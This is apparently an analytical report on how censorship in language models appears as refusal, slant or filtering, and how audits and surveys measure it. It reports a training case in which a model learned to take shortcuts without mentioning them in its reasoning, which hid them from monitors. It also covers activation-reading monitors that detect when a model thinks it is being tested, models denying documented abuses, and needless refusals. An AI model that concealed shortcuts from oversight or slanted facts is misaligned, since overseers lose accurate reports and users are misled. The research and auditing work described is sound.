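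In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals over copyright. When they amplified it, GPT-OSS refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work, including that of Rager and colleagues, had led the researchers to expect the political features, but they hadn't expected this one. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence that the method can find restrictions nobody thought to test for.

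The DeepSeek model also had a feature for agreement with the Party. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so the two findings are not independent, although Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the same research, presents the DeepSeek result as confirmation that the method works consistently across models.

In five runs of the comparison between Llama and Qwen, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time and the American one four times, but the narrower Chinese features appeared only two or three times. A single comparison can also flag thousands of features, most of which don't correspond to important differences in behaviour. In earlier, preliminary work at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be harder to interpret than shared ones.

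Anthropic recommends the method as a first screening, to help auditors decide where to look. They can't use it to determine whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its training text. It may not help them recover particular facts either. Casademunt and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder for that purpose and found that most features reflected only the words already in the text.

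### Why slant is harder to locate than refusal

A refusal usually begins within the first few words and uses similar wording whatever the subject, so researchers can easily separate refused requests from answered ones to find a refusal direction. Slant can be anywhere in an answer. When an account of 1989 leaves out the killings, no token marks the omission, and researchers have to decide which answers are slanted before they can look for a direction.

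Even in a good set of slanted and frank answers, the two groups would probably also differ in length, tone and detail, and the resulting direction would mix slant with these other differences. It might respond to praise of the government but miss a dry summary that leaves out a massacre.

Lie detectors have a related problem. They work best when a model's output contradicts what its activations represent. If the model learned the official account from its training text, there may be no such contradiction. When the copy of Llama 2 that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted news called China democratic, its activations might have looked the same as they do for any other statement the model treats as true. A detector that looks for false sentences will also miss an answer that slants only by omission.

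The Chinese feature in Qwen shows that researchers can sometimes locate a slant, at least when it is strong and concerns a subject they already suspect. They have not yet done the same for an answer that leaves out one fact.

### Models altered to stop refusing

If refusal and slant are separate, removing one should leave the other. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove Chinese censorship. On Perplexity's own benchmark, the model showed no political censorship. When Rager and colleagues ran their crawler on a 70-billion-weight version, it refused ten groups of subjects that are sensitive in China when its weights were stored at 8-bit precision, but none of them at the more precise 16-bit setting.

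When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and apologised, as the original R1 does. The 16-bit version described pro-democracy demonstrations by students, intellectuals and workers. Perplexity's API had the same problem as the 8-bit version, because the company had tested the 16-bit version but was running the 8-bit one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

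Rounding may explain why the refusals came back. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, which are about 0.0078 apart if spaced evenly from −1 to just under 1. Suppose Perplexity's training changed a weight from 0.500 to 0.503. Both numbers round to 0.500, so compression erases the change. If this happened to enough weights, the compressed model would behave much like the compressed original. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their result shows that an audit's findings about one version can be false of another, even when both have the same name.

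The crawler counted refusals, so its results don't show whether R1 1776 is still slanted. An answer that called the Tiananmen protesters rioters and left out the deaths would have passed. The quoted answer about Tiananmen is encouraging, but it is only one example.

Altered Qwen models show some signs of remaining slant. Clément Dumas, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a forum comment that versions of Qwen that comply with every request often give answers favourable to the Party. Dumas suggests that almost any further training may remove the refusals and reveal the official answers behind them. This is an anecdote and a guess, but it fits other evidence. Casademunt and colleagues included versions of their two models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These versions weren't among the most truthful, and no method in the study eliminated all false answers.

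The slant therefore probably remains in many altered models, although it need not. Suppressing the political feature in Qwen ended the refusal and made the answer more truthful, and Hirundo reports that its modified model stopped writing less secure code for American clients. For R1 1776, a researcher could find out by giving the original and altered models the same questions and counting which facts each one omits or contradicts. Casademunt and colleagues have published their 90 questions and the accompanying facts, so most of the materials already exist. Until someone does this, a developer who reports only that refusals have disappeared may have replaced visible censorship with a form that users can't see.

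### What the weights don't contain

External filters, system prompts and search engines are not part of a model's weights. Even a perfect audit of DeepSeek's weights would miss the output filter that deletes answers about Xi Jinping in DeepSeek's own service, and it couldn't show which pages the service's search engine leaves out. An auditor who wants to know what users experience has to test the service as well.

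Outsiders can't examine the weights of the leading American commercial models. They can still show such a model its own answers and ask it whether those answers are accurate, because that test uses only text. Probes and feature comparisons require access to the model's internals, so the company must either run those tests itself or give outsiders access. Jiralerspong and Bricken used four small open-weight models, and Anthropic notes that their method hasn't yet been applied to frontier models.

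### Written reasoning and its limits

Some models display the reasoning they write before an answer, and anyone can read it without the weights. This reasoning has been useful evidence of slant. Grok's reasoning showed the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, and Qiu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers. But training can also change the reasoning so that it no longer shows what influenced the answer.

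In October 2026, Google described an accidental case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working better than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

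The shortcuts were not political, but a similar penalty could hide censorship. If a developer lowered the reward whenever the reasoning mentioned a forbidden event, the model might learn to leave the event out of its reasoning and still write a slanted answer. Comparing the reasoning with the answer would then not reveal the omission. A Chinese developer could have an ordinary reason to impose such a penalty, since users can read the reasoning and the law holds the company responsible for it.

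Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Turning activations into text

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argues that this makes tools for reading activations more urgent. One of the newest tools produces ordinary sentences instead of a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training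 rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about them.

The tool could help with a problem in black-box audits, because it can reveal when a model treats a prompt as a possible test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool produced descriptions indicating that the model believed it was being evaluated, in cases where its written output didn't mention this. The researchers supported such findings with independent methods. They have also released trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so auditors could look for descriptions that mention an event while the model writes an answer that omits it.

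But a description can sound convincing and still be wrong. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description that named the wrong protest might still help the second copy rebuild most of the numbers. An auditor who read "the model is avoiding the 1989 killings" would need to check it another way, for example by changing the question or suppressing a related feature.

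In December 2026 Lindsey, of Anthropic, wrote that the company already ran production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". Both mainly address AI systems that make mistakes or act against instructions. The tools have a further limitation in detecting political slant, because an auditor who reads a correct description of the activations still needs to know which facts the answer should have included.

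## How common is each form in today's models?

Most measurements of censorship in deployed models rely on questions and answers alone, and most of the questions are about China. Researchers also pick questions likely to provoke a refusal or a slanted answer, so none of the rates below describes ordinary use. The rates are more useful for comparing models, languages and kinds of request.

### Pan and Xu's figures for 2023 to early 2025

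In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The researchers aimed to ask each model all the questions in each of 100 conversations, in a new random order each time.

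A reply counted as a refusal only if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so a long, polite evasion counted as an answer. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Chinese models also wrote shorter answers. BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model, and GPT-4o's were the longest. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. The models may be leaving things out, but a short answer can also contain everything important.

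The study's closest measure of slant is the share of "completely inaccurate" responses, which lacked the key parts of the correct answer. A response about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate responses about 22% of the time. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, did so about 8% of the time, which is within the 6% to 10% range of the American GPT models.

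BaiChuan's low figure may be misleading, though, because the model refused 60% of the time and most of those refusals can't have counted as inaccurate. If the 8.3% is a share of all its responses, about 21% of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate (8.3 out of every 40). The same calculation gives about 34% for DeepSeek. The automatic scoring agreed with people only 83% of the time, so small differences mean little. Its standard for accuracy was also low, since an answer that correctly described Gao Yu's arrest and then justified it would have passed.

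Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter a great deal. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also do badly on harmless subjects, but the gap in refusals was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions.

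The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But it is only one model, and it came from a university, which may also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

Some refusals affected people with no interest in politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

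These figures are now old. Of the nine models, only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025, and the rest are from 2023.

### Chinese models in late 2026

By October 2026, most new Chinese models rarely refused political questions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked models from China, the United States and elsewhere hundreds of sensitive questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but the other recent Chinese models usually answered, and often endorsed the Chinese government's official positions.

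Chinese models sometimes criticised China. Asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and pointed to documentation by the United Nations and journalists. A model's answers could also vary with the setting. Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Models were generally less favourable when told that an American company was using them, or when run inside a coding agent, software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks.

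A few models, including OpenAI's latest image model, showed slant in routine work by inserting official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Users might not check for this in an ordinary task.

Vals AI's measure is broader than quiet slant. It counts a response as leaning towards China if the response repeats an official position or sides with government authority on a question of values. A model can side with authority openly and without leaving out any facts. Vals AI's business is testing models, so it benefits when buyers worry about the differences between them, but it has less at stake than a company that sells an alternative to a Chinese model.

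Jarvis AI's Czech article *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a test published on 28 September by Aleph Alpha, a German company that sells "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses. Aleph Alpha chose 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China and put them to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its grading system judged only 17% to 41% of the answers to be balanced, depending on the model. In the rest, the models repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused.

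Models with similar scores on this test can behave differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. If it gave balanced answers to at least 17%, then at most about 16% of its answers were slanted or evasive. A model that never refused but scored in the same range would have given slanted or evasive answers to at least 59%. The Western models also scored below 100%, with Claude Sonnet 5 giving a balanced answer 70% of the time and Mistral Small 92%.

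A model can also add slant at the end of an otherwise reasonable answer. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and finished by defending China's management of the internet. CEIAS found a similar pattern in April. On sensitive questions about other countries, Kimi switched to the Communist Party's messages in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four.

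*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports the highest recent figure, from a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The company Interpretic AI asked the model Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Another language model judged the answers and classed those to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions (87%) as censored. With so few questions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

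A larger uncertainty is what "censored" means here. Interpretic AI doesn't say which model did the judging or whether anyone checked its decisions, and the 87% isn't broken down into refusals and slanted answers. The company published the figure alongside a score of 3.5% for its own modified version of Qwen, so it had a reason to want a large gap. Hirundo, which also releases modified Qwen models, tested Qwen3-Coder on its own 500 questions and judged 46.6% of the answers to contain censorship, bias or propaganda. The two companies tested different models with different questions, so the figures can't be combined into one rate for Qwen.

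News reports often blur the same distinction. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes research in which Qwen didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. "Off limits" suggests a refusal, but a model can also fail to acknowledge an event by denying it or changing the subject.

Most of these numbers come from companies with products to sell, so the exact percentages deserve caution. The general finding is more secure because Casademunt and colleagues, who weren't selling a modified model, also got many false answers from Qwen3 models.

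### Requests to criticise a government

Models from other countries also refuse political requests, and they refuse more often when the government concerned is repressive. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It asked them for material about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

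All the requests were in English, and each named a leader, an office, an institution or the government as a whole. The researchers repeated each request five times, which produced 13,524 responses. When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. These figures are averages, and refusal rates differed widely between models.

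| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The same report's table on Taiwan gives different rates for several of these models. The labels in that table are probably wrong, because the two sets of figures agree if we assume that someone listed the results alphabetically by model and then attached the names in a different order.

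The researchers had switched off the adjustable filters of the cloud services they used, so these were most likely trained refusals. The reasons the models gave were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about the Saudi crown prince, saying it couldn't criticise him "or any other specific political leader". But it made the flyer in all five attempts for Donald Trump and all five for King Charles.

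The gap may have causes other than repressive laws. The flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there and might be arrested. Models mentioned this danger in some of their refusals. The legal explanation also doesn't fit Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause.

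The count of refusals also includes some slant. If a model wrote a flyer that was neutral or full of praise, the researchers recorded a refusal because the model hadn't done what they asked, even though a user would see an answer.

Other questions called for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job or whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The models refused these questions 41% of the time for both groups of places, but their answers differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 60 questions about China and took the government's side every time. DeepSeek-R1 took the government's side in 84% of its 56 answers, and Grok 4 Fast did in 2% of 60. Grok 4 Fast was almost as negative about Chile, though, so its low score may reflect a general reluctance to support leaders.

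Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, and one of the ten models, Llama 4 Maverick, was Meta's own. The board says Meta had no role in the research, and the results for Meta's model were not flattering.

### European models that answer differently in Chinese

Slant in favour of the Chinese government also appears in models from companies that China doesn't regulate. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected 4,409 answers on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and Tiananmen between 23 and 31 October, in French, English, Chinese and Portuguese. When Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was asked in Chinese about the internment camps in Xinjiang, 69 of its 70 answers denied that the camps existed. None of its answers in French or English did.

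The French and English samples were small, with no denials in ten answers. By the calculation used earlier for refusals, the true rate could be as high as about 26%. That is still far below 99%, so the difference between the languages is real for this subject. Mistral Medium may not slant its other answers in Chinese as badly. Many of the denials were just "no", and Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed their results, sometimes substantially.

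Mistral has both a model that slants its answers in Chinese and one that refuses some requests in Chinese. The second, Mistral Large 4, refused to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of 4 June 1989, and sometimes cited Chinese law. Mistral didn't reply to Mendès France's questions, so the cause is unknown. Chinese state media in the training text could have contributed, since Waight and colleagues found such material in public collections.

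A model may also pick up censorship from training on another model's output. Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state, answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions on the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989. It did so 11 times out of 12 in Chinese, nine in Portuguese and six in English. EuroLLM, the European model its developers started from, never answered "no", so the denials came from Amália's later training. The developers had used DeepSeek to generate some of the safety data for that training and a tool from Alibaba to sort that data, but other changes in the training could also have caused the denials.

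Aleph Alpha makes a similar argument about Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, which repeated the Party's position in 17% of its answers. According to Jarvis AI, about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million training records came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. That is only 0.04%, but those records could have affected its answers if few of the others dealt with Chinese politics. To test this, researchers would have to retrain the model without them.

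Many European services run Chinese models. Göttingen's university computing centre offers DeepSeek and six versions of Qwen to researchers and students. In Mendès France's test, Qwen 3.5 on the French host OVHcloud refused or recited the official line about two-thirds of the time. The rate was 77% in English and 44% in French. In one answer, the model described 4 June 1989 as "a normal date in the calendar".

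An operator's additions to a model can make a difference. The Swiss company Infomaniak, whose assistant relies partly on Qwen, told Mendès France that it uses instructions, filters and checks against sources such as Wikipedia. The assistant answered correctly in a few tests.

Chinese models reach many more people through products like these than through Chinese chat services alone. Luria writes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Downloads don't measure how many people use a model, though, and most people who use a product built on Qwen will never ask it about Tiananmen.

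### What recent tests say about filters

Most recent studies use an API or a downloaded model, so they provide much less information about external filters. The counts Ablove and colleagues made in March 2025 therefore remain the best guide.

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes 2025 tests of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts. When the testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as soon as "Liu" appeared. This looks like an output filter reacting to Liu Xiaobo. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the public project SpeechMap recorded many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max in May 2025 and interpreted them as a second layer of censorship in the API.

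Political restrictions may also enter filters made by Western companies. Many businesses use small "decision models" to decide which requests their AI systems may answer, and some of these are based on Qwen, a Chinese model. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports how such models rated requests on a 100-point scale of how much they deserved restriction. Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. The gap was nearly the same for Cloudflare's model, about five points for Google's, and almost zero for OpenAI's.

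A higher rating leads to a block only if it crosses the operator's threshold. If an operator blocked everything above 50, a request that would score 40 about Brazil would score 56 about China and be blocked, while a request that scored 20 about Brazil would pass in both cases. The figures don't show how many real requests were blocked. Leybovich's company, Hirundo, released patched versions of these models with the article, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

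### The studies side by side

The table gives the main results by form of censorship, language and date. None of these studies counted blocks by filters in a comparable way.

| Study | Date of test | Language | Refusals | Slanted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and Xu | 2023 and 2025 | Chinese | Chinese models 10–60%, American models 0–2.8% | Completely inaccurate: Chinese models 8–22%, GPT models 6–10% |
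| Reporters Without Borders | 2025 | Mostly Chinese | Most frequent from DeepSeek | Long, sometimes misleading answers from Ernie and Qwen |
| Oversight Board | March 2026 | English | Flyers and limericks: 34% for restrictive places, 14% for permissive ones | DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured China's government in 60 of 60 opinions |
| Jarvis AI, on Aleph Alpha | September 2026 (published) | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro about two-thirds | 59–83% of Chinese models' responses not balanced, including refusals |
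| Ozerov | October 2026 (published) | Five languages | Rare in recent Chinese models except DeepSeek's | Frequent in recent Chinese models |
| *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, on Interpretic AI | October 2026 | Chinese | Not separated from slant | 87% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers censored in either form |
| Mendès France | October 2026 | Chinese | Mistral Large 4 refused to write tributes for 4 June | Mistral Medium denied the Xinjiang camps in 69 of 70 answers |

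### Have refusals given way to slant?

The table seems to show Chinese models moving from refusal to slant over time. The national standard's 5% limit on refusals is a good reason to expect this. But the early and late studies also asked different questions, tested different companies' models, and scored the answers differently, so these differences may explain some or all of the apparent change.

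DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer whose refusals several of these studies report separately, and it shows no sign of a shift between refusal and slant. Its model refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions in 2025 and about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's in 2026. Those percentages aren't comparable, but the Oversight Board asked two DeepSeek models the same questions. The newer one, V3.2, refused slightly more often than R1 to criticise restrictive governments and gave slightly more favourable opinions about China.

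The kind of request can affect the result as much as the model's age does. DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.7% of Lim and Röttger's everyday writing tasks in Chinese, about a tenth of the rate that Pan and Xu found for a DeepSeek model from roughly the same period. In the Oversight Board's test, V3.2 refused a third of the requests for critical material about restrictive places but answered every opinion question about China with support for the government. A test that used only one of these two kinds of request would have missed either the refusals or the slant.

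The studies also cover different companies. Pan and Xu's highest refusal rate came from BaiChuan, which doesn't appear in the later tests. The later results rely heavily on Qwen, which was already giving long, slanted answers in 2025. When Reporters Without Borders asked about camps for Uyghurs, Qwen called the reports "baseless speculation". GLM's low refusal rate isn't new either, since its predecessor ChatGLM refused only 10% of Pan and Xu's questions.

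Slant also appeared in earlier models. In an early test of Chinese chatbots, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* gave DeepSeek a "gold star" for following the Party line, both on its official site and when run elsewhere. Qwen's answers varied with the platform and the language. Pan and Xu's scoring would have missed much of this, because it recorded an answer as inaccurate only if it lacked all the key facts. A half-true answer that counted as a success in 2023 would probably fail Aleph Alpha's 2026 test for balance.

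Even a single study can show different trends depending on how it treats refusals. Vals AI's chart runs from −1 for criticism of China to +1 for support, and readers can count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. Suppose an old model refuses 60 questions out of 100, supports the government on 30 and criticises it on 10, while a new model refuses none, supports the government on 60 and criticises it on 40. If each supportive answer scores +1 and each critical one −1, the average stays at 0.2 when refusals count as 0, but falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when they count as +1 and from 0.5 to 0.2 when they are left out.

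| Treatment of refusals | Old model | New model | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score as 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| Score as +1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Much less favourable to China |
| Leave out | 0.50 | 0.20 | Less favourable to China |

Yet the new model gives twice as many pro-government answers as the old one. An average lean can't show whether slant has replaced refusal, so researchers have to report the two separately.

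LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) reports that political bias has increased. That may be true, but the company was launching its own framework for measuring such bias, and an increase wouldn't by itself mean that refusals had fallen.

Slant is therefore probably the more common form in most current Chinese models, with DeepSeek as the main exception. Refusals may well have fallen at some companies, especially since the 5% limit came in. But the evidence for a general shift from refusal to slant is weak, because the early studies mainly measured refusals and could detect only the crudest slant. Much of the apparent change comes from differences in the studies' questions, models and scoring.

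Questions asked in Chinese usually produce more censorship, but not always. When the China Media Project's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a threat to national security, the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely than the Chinese one. This was a single question, but because the language can affect the answer, a fall in refusals between an older test in Chinese and a newer one in English would prove little.

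A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because many older open-weight models are still available. Researchers could put Pan and Xu's questions to the 2023, 2025 and 2026 versions of Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek in the same languages, and score refusals and missing facts separately. Interpretic AI has already collected one 2026 model's answers to the sensitive questions, so a first step would be to sort the 98 censored answers into refusals and slanted replies.

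## Which form does most harm to what people know?

How much harm a form of censorship does depends on what people believe after reading a reply and whether they can still find out the truth. Slanted answers are probably more common than refusals in most current Chinese models, but that doesn't necessarily make them more harmful.

### Five kinds of harm

Epistemic harm is damage to what people believe, know or can find out. The most obvious kind is a false belief. Anyone who trusted Mistral Medium's Chinese answers about Xinjiang would believe that the internment camps never existed. A more common kind is missing knowledge, which all three forms of censorship can cause. A reader who asks about 1989 and gets a refusal still doesn't know what happened.

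Censorship can also make people wrongly confident in what they know, which is a separate harm from keeping facts from them. Suppose two people who know nothing about the killings of 1989 ask a model what happened. One gets a refusal, and the other reads that the government "took measures to restore order". Neither learns about the deaths, but only the second thinks the question has been answered.

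Censorship can also make people distrust true answers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an event happened, and that a model is right 90% of the time. If the model correctly says the event happened, the reader becomes 90% sure. If the reader had caught the model hiding something and now thought it was right only 60% of the time, the same answer would make them only 60% sure.

Finally, people can lose chances to correct an error. Someone who believes a misleading newspaper report may later see a rival paper or talk to a neighbour who read one. A chatbot gives one answer in private, and a neighbour who uses the same model may get an answer with the same omission.

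### Harm to the people an answer is about

These five harms all fall on the reader. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) also considers the people whose experiences a model denies or distorts. It builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of epistemic injustice, in which testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes people disbelieve a speaker, and hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of someone's experience.

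Kay and colleagues describe four ways generative AI can contribute. A model can repeat prejudices from its training text, or people can use it to fabricate claims that discredit a group. It can misrepresent a culture it has learned little about. It can also give some groups worse access to information than others, which Kay and colleagues call access injustice.

A model that denies the Xinjiang camps therefore harms former detainees as well as readers. When a detainee describes the camps, the listener may already have heard from a seemingly neutral source that they don't exist. This matters only if the listener trusts the model more than the witness. People who expect not to be believed may also stop speaking, so others don't learn what they know. A refusal gives the witness no support, but at least it doesn't contradict them.

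The language in which someone asks a question can be enough to cause access injustice. Kay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For one strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew. Two communities in a conflict can therefore ask the same question and get different death tolls. If they later compare figures, each may dismiss the other's as propaganda, so conversation becomes a less reliable way to correct the error.

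Epistemic injustice covers only some censorship, because it concerns prejudice against people with little power. It fits censorship about the Uyghurs much better than censorship about Qin Gang, a foreign minister, although the reader loses a fact in both cases. The evidence is also mostly about what models wrote, not what readers came to believe. In one example, ChatGPT denied the abuses in Xinjiang because testers had asked it to write from the Communist Party's point of view. A user who requests propaganda is unlikely to be misled by it.

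### What a reader can infer from the reply

The main argument that slant does the most harm is that a refusal can tell the reader something, while a false answer points the wrong way. Suppose an event really happened, but a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that someone invented it. The reader asks a model and updates this belief with Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(reply | event is real) / P(reply | event is invented)

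The odds are the probability that the event happened divided by the probability that it didn't, and they start at 1. The fraction on the right is how often the reader expects this reply for real events divided by how often they expect it for invented ones. The table shows what different readers would conclude.

| Reply | What the reader assumes about the model | Fraction | Belief that the event happened |
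| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | It refuses on 90% of real events of this kind and 10% of invented ones | 0.9 / 0.1 | 90% |
| Refusal | Refusals mean nothing | 1 | 50% |
| Denial | It is right 90% of the time | 0.1 / 0.9 | 10% |
| Denial | It always denies events of this kind | 1 / 1 | 50% |

The event did happen, so a higher number is closer to the truth. A reader who knows that the model always denies such events can ignore the denial but learns nothing from it, and so ends up no better informed than someone who ignores refusals.

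Most audiences will include both kinds of reader. If a share k of readers understand how the model behaves and the rest don't, the audience's average belief is 50 + 40k percent after a refusal and 10 + 40k percent after a denial. If k is a quarter, the averages are 60% and 20%. The gap is 40 points for any k, provided that k is the same for both replies.

A false claim of ignorance can mislead as badly as a denial. If a reader starts out 50% sure that an event is real, and thinks the model would know of 90% of real events of this kind and no invented ones, then a claim of ignorance is a tenth as likely for a real event as for an invented one. The reader's belief falls to about 9%. An external filter that reports a connection fault is less harmful, because readers who believe the message will stay at 50% and may try again.

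However, the example overstates how much refusals reveal, because it assumes that the model rarely refuses to discuss invented events. Filters often react to a name or phrase, whether the claim about it is true or false. The more often a service refuses questions about invented events, the less a refusal suggests that an event is real.

| Refuses on real events | Refuses on invented events | Belief after a refusal |
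| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

Refusals can even create false beliefs. Suppose there is a false rumour that a Chinese leader has resigned, and a filter blocks every question that contains the leader's name. A reader who expects the model to behave as in the top row will become 90% sure that the rumour is true.

### Inference from silence

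Economists have studied when people should treat silence as bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who knows more than the buyer about a product's quality and wants to sell as much as possible. The salesman can conceal facts but can't lie. Milgrom showed that if the buyer reasons correctly, the salesman will reveal everything relevant to the purchase.

To see why, suppose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. If every salesman kept quiet, the buyer would expect average quality, 2.5. Salesmen with products of quality 3 or 4 would then do better to reveal it. Once they do, silence means a quality of 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so salesmen with quality 2 reveal it too. Only salesmen with quality 1 stay quiet, so the buyer can treat silence as proof of the worst quality.

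This reasoning depends on two strong assumptions, that the salesman's reports are never false and that the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. An honest refusal satisfies both, because it makes no false claim and shows that something is missing. A fabricated answer violates the first assumption, and an answer that quietly omits a fact violates the second.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A reader could treat a short, flattering answer about a government the same way. But the reader would have to know that someone chose the facts to flatter the government, and a quiet slant conceals that.

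A censored model also differs from Milgrom's salesman, who conceals facts because they are unfavourable. A Chinese service may withhold an answer because the subject is sensitive, even if the facts are harmless. For example, Qwen's filter removed an answer saying that Xi Jinping leads China, a fact that is neither secret nor embarrassing. So a refusal is better evidence that somebody considers a subject sensitive than that any particular claim about it is true.

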